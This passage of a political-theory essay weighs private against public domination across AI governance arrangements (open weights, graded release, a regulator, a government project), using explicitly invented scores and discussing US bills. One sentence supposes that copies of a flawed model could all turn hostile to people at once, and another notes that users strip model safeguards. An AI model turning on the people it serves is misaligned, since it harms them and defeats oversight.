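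Foreigners could get some control over American decisions about chips and AI without voting in American elections. The United States could consult other governments before its rules took effect and let an international panel hear appeals from companies it refused. Countries that supply essential equipment could also refuse to cooperate unless they had a share in the decisions, which would be a small step toward Deudney's mutual restraint.

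A joint American and Chinese monopoly would need much stronger arrangements of this kind, because nearly four in five people live in neither country and would have no control over the monopoly even if both were perfect democracies.

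## How can the two kinds of domination be weighed against each other?

A new AI agency would give officials power over companies, and if it worked well, it would also protect people from those companies. Whether people ended up freer would depend on how much power officials and companies each had over them, and how far the people themselves controlled that power. Republican theorists have never settled on a unit for measuring domination, but they broadly agree on what matters.

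### Intensity and extent

Suppose one company can cancel your music subscription and another can lock you out of the software you need for your job. The second company has more power over you, because the choice it can interfere in matters more. Power is also worse when it is easy to use, like the slaveholder's power in Ingham and Lovett's model. The same power is less threatening if you control it, for example because a court would promptly order the company to let you back in.

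Pettit uses *intensity* for how strongly people are protected against domination in the choices they have, and *extent* for the range of worthwhile options they can choose among without being dominated. Extent shrinks when an option disappears or becomes too expensive, whatever the cause.

The intensity of domination and the extent of people's choices can vary separately. If voters who control their government ban AI models that can design viruses, a biologist may lose a useful tool without being dominated. If a company offers her the same model on terms that it can change overnight, she has the tool but depends on the company's goodwill. A comparison has to include both intensity and extent. Otherwise, a community with rules for every detail of life could count as perfectly free as long as its members controlled the rules.

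Most companies can interfere in far fewer choices than a state can, but their customers seldom have anything like a vote, a constitution or an independent appeal. A more powerful state may therefore dominate people less than a company does, if its citizens really control it.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They concern one woman in a community of 1,000 people, and only the powers over her that come from AI. Each relation gets a score:

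score = exposure × (1 − control)

Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a person's important choices another party can interfere in with how easily it can do so. Control also runs from 0, where nothing restrains the other party except its own will, to 1, where it can interfere only on the person's terms.

Under open access, each of the other 999 people has a powerful model. No single one of them can do much to her, and ordinary law restrains them fairly well. In the second arrangement, three firms hold the models. She depends on all three, and contracts and competition restrain them only moderately. In the third, the state has the only models and could use them to interfere in most of her life, but elections and courts control it well. The last row shows the same state after its citizens have lost control of it.

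| Arrangement | Exposure | Control | Score of each relation | Number of relations | Sum | Worst relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Three firms | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Controlled state | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Uncontrolled state | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Of the first three arrangements, open access is the worst if we add up all the relations of domination, but the best if we compare only the worst relation in each. The three firms do worse than the controlled state on both measures.

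Republicans have reasons to use both rules. Schmidt compares gun regimes by counting how many villagers could shoot how many others, which is a way of adding up domination. But the story of the kindly slaveholder is about a single relation, and the slave would not be much freer if everyone except his master were harmless.

### What happens when the state escapes control

The last row is a problem for anyone who compares domination by summing. The uncontrolled state can interfere in most of the woman's life and nothing restrains it, yet its sum is 0.80, lower than the 0.999 for open access. Under this rule, she should prefer a master to 999 neighbors who each pose a tiny threat that the law mostly contains.

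Adding up the scores makes the result depend on population, which is a worse problem than the numbers being invented. With 800 people in the community instead of 1,000, the sum for open access would be 0.799, just below the uncontrolled state's, yet the choice between a tyrant and one's neighbors shouldn't depend on whether the community has 200 more people. No single relation can score more than 1, so once the community has 1,002 members, the sum for open access is higher than the score of any master, even one with total power and no restraint.

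A defender of adding up can reply that your exposure to each stranger would fall as the population grew, since most people in a city of a million will never come near you. This holds for muggers, but less so for swindlers who use AI to write to everyone at once. The reply also works only if exposure happens to fall fast enough.

Looking only at the worst relation has an equally serious defect. Suppose each of the 999 neighbors scored 0.17. The scores would add up to about 170, and the woman could hardly leave the house, but this rule would still rank her situation as better than the one with three firms at 0.18.

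A compromise is to add up the relations but give extra weight to the strong ones. If we square each score first, a relation that is twice as strong counts four times as much. The totals are then about 0.001 for open access, 0.006 for the controlled state, 0.10 for the three firms and 0.64 for the uncontrolled state. Even a slight extra weight removes the awkward result, because the uncontrolled state ranks worst if a relation that is twice as strong counts 2.06 times as much. Open access beats the controlled state only if such a relation counts about three times as much. Both thresholds rise with the population. Among a million people with the same exposures, the second would be almost nine times instead of about three.

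Another possibility is to leave out any relation so weak that a well-informed person could safely ignore it, in the spirit of Ingham and Lovett's test. Open access would then score zero, but this rule would also leave out the combined effect of thousands of small-time swindlers.

The uncontrolled state shows that simple addition is a poor measure of domination, because being at someone's mercy is different from facing many small risks. The sum is still useful to the woman as a rough measure of how much uncontrolled power surrounds her. She may reasonably want protection from that power, though mainly for safety.

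### Averages can hide a master

The example covers one person, but others in the same community may be much worse off. Suppose the state's control score is 0.9 for 900 citizens but only 0.2 for the other 100, because officials ignore their complaints and judges seldom believe them. The state then scores 0.08 for each member of the majority and 0.64 for each member of the minority.

The average is 0.136, which still looks better than the three firms. But a member of the minority would be better off with the firms under either rule, since the firms' sum is 0.54 and their worst relation is 0.18. Pettit's idea of control requires an equal share for everyone, so a republican can't accept the average as an answer to the minority's complaint. Supporters of a public AI project would have to show that the people with the least influence could control it too.

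### Failures that come together and mistakes that last

The score treats each relation as separate, so the sum is the same whether the neighbors' systems would turn hostile one at a time or all at once. If all 999 neighbors run copies of the same model and it has a hidden flaw, their systems might turn on people on the same day. The woman can probably cope with one neighbor's hostile system when 998 others can help her, but not with all of them at once.

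Checks on the state can also fail all at once. Suppose a court, a legislature and a newspaper could each stop an abuse by the state, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail once in 1,000 cases. If they all depend on the same AI system for their information, and faults in that system account for every failure, all three fail once in 10. Examining each institution separately would not reveal the difference, because each one fails 1 time in 10 either way.

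The score also describes a single moment, so it doesn't reflect that some arrangements are much easier to undo than others. Suppose the controlled state has a 2 percent chance each year of escaping its citizens' control. If they could always regain control after a year, the woman's average score over a long period would be about 0.09, barely worse than the original 0.08. If they could never regain it, the state would have a 33 percent chance of being out of control after 20 years, and her expected score at that point would be about 0.32. A permanent power therefore needs much better control from the start than one that voters can take back.

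Open weights are also permanent, since nobody can recall the copies.

### Releasing models by degrees

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system that avoids choosing between open and closed models. A developer that keeps its model's weights today can publish them next year, so under this system a model becomes more open as evidence accumulates that its risks are manageable. Developers could share capable models widely under the right conditions, and would withhold or restrict them where there was a credible threat of misuse.

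The label "open-weight" covers very different models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a rule that treated all open-weight models alike would either restrict harmless ones or allow dangerous ones.

A model is hard to control after its weights are released, even when its owner has set rules for its use. Meta prohibited military use in its license, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway. Users can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident when they train it further for a harmless task. Someone therefore has to exercise effective control before the weights are public.

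Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. If each company sets its own standard, the least careful one decides what everyone is exposed to. A graded system therefore needs a common standard and someone to set and enforce it. Özcan and colleagues assign this work to AI safety institutes and international bodies, with governments as enforcers. So graded release still depends on public power, although it may need less than a government project would.

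From a republican point of view, it matters where the burden of proof lies. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only on credible evidence that people can manage the risks. That is sensible for a model that might help someone make a disease, but a developer that profits from secrecy would have little reason to collect the evidence. The public would have more control if an outside body could start the assessment itself, publish its reasons and require a decision by a fixed date.

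Delay also reduces the extent of people's freedom. GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and many new contributors lived in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet of how much the most advanced open models contribute. Still, a programmer in Nairobi who can't get a model loses an option because of a judgment about risk that people in Brussels or Washington may have made.

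### Three proposals for an American regulator

Three US proposals would give a public body the power to block a dangerous model. None was law as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

According to its title page, the original *FRONTIER Act* was a U.S. House bill for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed it as unusually promising. The bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked on it with Obernolte, has since revised it. Her version would not override stronger state laws, but it contains no binding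 federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system, in which nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Targeted News Service carried his announcement that he was introducing it on December 3. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations to test models.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The bill would also let the Commerce Department's AI center limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say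 could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

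How much each of the three threatens freedom depends on how the government's power is controlled, as well as how much power it gets. Ranked by the amount of power alone, FRONTIER would be the safest and SAFE the most dangerous. But Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If officials already decide informally which models companies may release, a law giving them the same power under published rules could reduce public domination. By Lovett's standard it would, if the rules reliably constrained officials. By Pettit's, it would also matter whether citizens could contest the decisions.

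SAFE has some protections of this kind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises due process alongside strong oversight, and says the emergency power to stop a model is for serious and immediate danger. It also calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. That would divide authority as Pettit recommends, because California could still act if a federal agency neglected its job. But developers would also have to satisfy more officials, any of whom might be unreasonable.

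The liability rule protects people differently, by giving victims responsive control. If an AI agent damaged a small company's systems, the company could seek compensation without first persuading an official to act. But compensation would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the developer might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest weakness of SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that period, the public would have a power to stop models but not most of the routine testing that should help officials decide when to use it.

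### Who would control the regulator?

The Commerce Department already has a center for testing AI that was meant to be independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The president is elected, so this need not mean that the center has escaped public control. But an informal instruction is hard to contest. A company that the center turned down could challenge a published reason in court, but would struggle to prove that a phone call had influenced the decision. A rival's customers would have the same trouble proving influence if the center approved the rival's dangerous model as a favor. A law that gave the center new powers would therefore need to protect its staff from dismissal and require a record of its contacts with the White House.

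A regulator can also have too little power in practice. Commenting on an earlier framework for federal testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a testing requirement binds companies only as far as the agency can keep up with their releases. The framework relied on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from nothing. The institute thought government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

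Some companies would prefer a narrower law. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. A republican should not reject a high legal threshold for stopping a release on that ground alone, because it also protects developers and their customers from officials with a grudge. But if the agency can hardly ever meet the threshold, the company still decides whether to release the model.

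Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator raises control over each of the three firms from 0.4 to 0.7. Each firm then scores 0.09, for a total of 0.27. The regulator can block models but can't run them, so the woman's exposure to it is only 0.2, and with control of 0.9 it scores 0.02. The sum falls from 0.54 to 0.29 and the worst relation from 0.18 to 0.09, so adding a public power has made her freer on both rules.

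If the public loses control of the regulator but the regulator still restrains the firms, the sum rises to 0.47 and the worst relation to 0.20. If the regulator also stops restraining the firms, perhaps because they have captured it, the sum rises to 0.74. That sum is worse than with no regulator and nearly as bad as the uncontrolled government project's 0.80. However, the worst relation is still 0.20, compared with 0.80 for the project. A failed regulator does less damage than a failed government project because the regulator never held the models.

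### Five arrangements compared

The present American arrangement is close to company gatekeeping, apart from the government's informal influence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The accord was voluntary, so it has the same weakness as other company self-restraint. The table compares gatekeeping with four alternatives, assuming an ordinary state exists under all five.

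| Arrangement | Private domination | Public domination | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gatekeeping | High for those who need the strongest models, but fewer strangers have dangerous tools | Little new legal power, though officials can put informal pressure on a few firms | Yes, by law, but less easily as the firms grow |
| Open weights | Suppliers lose power. Criminals, employers and owners of many chips may gain it | A government can't easily cut people off, but can use the models itself | No, once others have copied the weights |
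| Graded release | Falls for models that pass, but remains for those that stay closed | Moderate, and depends on who judges the evidence | A closed model can be opened later, but not the reverse |
| Public regulator able to block models | Falls if the regulator tests well and resists capture | Limited to blocking and setting conditions, if courts and legislature keep it so | Yes, while the legislature can change the law |
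| One government project | Lowest, if nobody else can obtain the models | Highest exposure, so nearly everything depends on control | Perhaps not, if the project helps its rulers stay in power |

Some of these approaches can be combined. A regulator could run the graded system, approving open release for most models and blocking it for a few. A government project could develop only the most dangerous systems and leave the rest to companies.

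No arrangement in the table has the lowest risk of both public and private domination. The government project does best on private domination because it concentrates so much power in public hands. Open weights make it harder for a government to cut people off, but they help criminals for the same reason. The arrangements in the middle rows are attractive partly because their failures would be smaller, but they require the most from institutions. An agency that approves models by degrees has to understand them, keep up with the companies, and resist pressure from the companies and the president.

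### Disagreements about facts and about the rule

People who disagree about these arrangements often talk past each other because some disagree about what would happen and others about how to weigh it. One way to distinguish these disagreements is to ask whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same estimates of what would happen.

Suppose two people accept every number in the first table except the state's control score, and disagree about whether the state or the three firms should hold the models. If they add up the domination in all the relations, the state is better when its control score is above 0.325. If they compare only the worst relation, the score has to be above 0.775. Someone who thinks the score is 0.9 will prefer the state under both rules, and someone who thinks it is 0.2 will prefer the firms under both. Their disagreement is factual, about courts, elections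 and how officials behave. The choice of rule decides the matter only if the score is between 0.325 and 0.775.

Evidence can help answer many of the factual questions. One can check an agency's capacity, which worries the Institute for Security and Technology, by counting how many models it tested properly before their release. How much time restricting weights gains depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, though the gap appeared shorter after Kimi K3 came out. If the gap is only a few months, company gatekeeping protects people from strangers only briefly, unless the companies or the government can also stop others from publishing weights.

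Other disagreements would remain however much evidence we had. Two people might agree on how many frauds open weights would cause and how many businesses they would free from dependence on a supplier, yet disagree about whether many small threats can outweigh one large dependence. They might also disagree about how much present danger to accept in order to leave future citizens a choice, or how many deaths an agency must prevent to justify a given loss of control. Republican theory rules out a few answers, such as disregarding a master's power because he is kind, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration.

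The choice between open access and a controlled state depends on facts about the neighbors as well as on the rule. If 999 neighbors score 0.001 each, the state would need a control score above 0.998 to beat them on the worst-relation rule, and no state is that well controlled. But suppose one neighbor has far more computers than the rest and works from a country that won't arrest him, so he can hold the whole community to ransom. With exposure of 0.6 and control of 0.5, he would score 0.30. That one neighbor would make open access worse than both the three firms and the controlled state on either rule.
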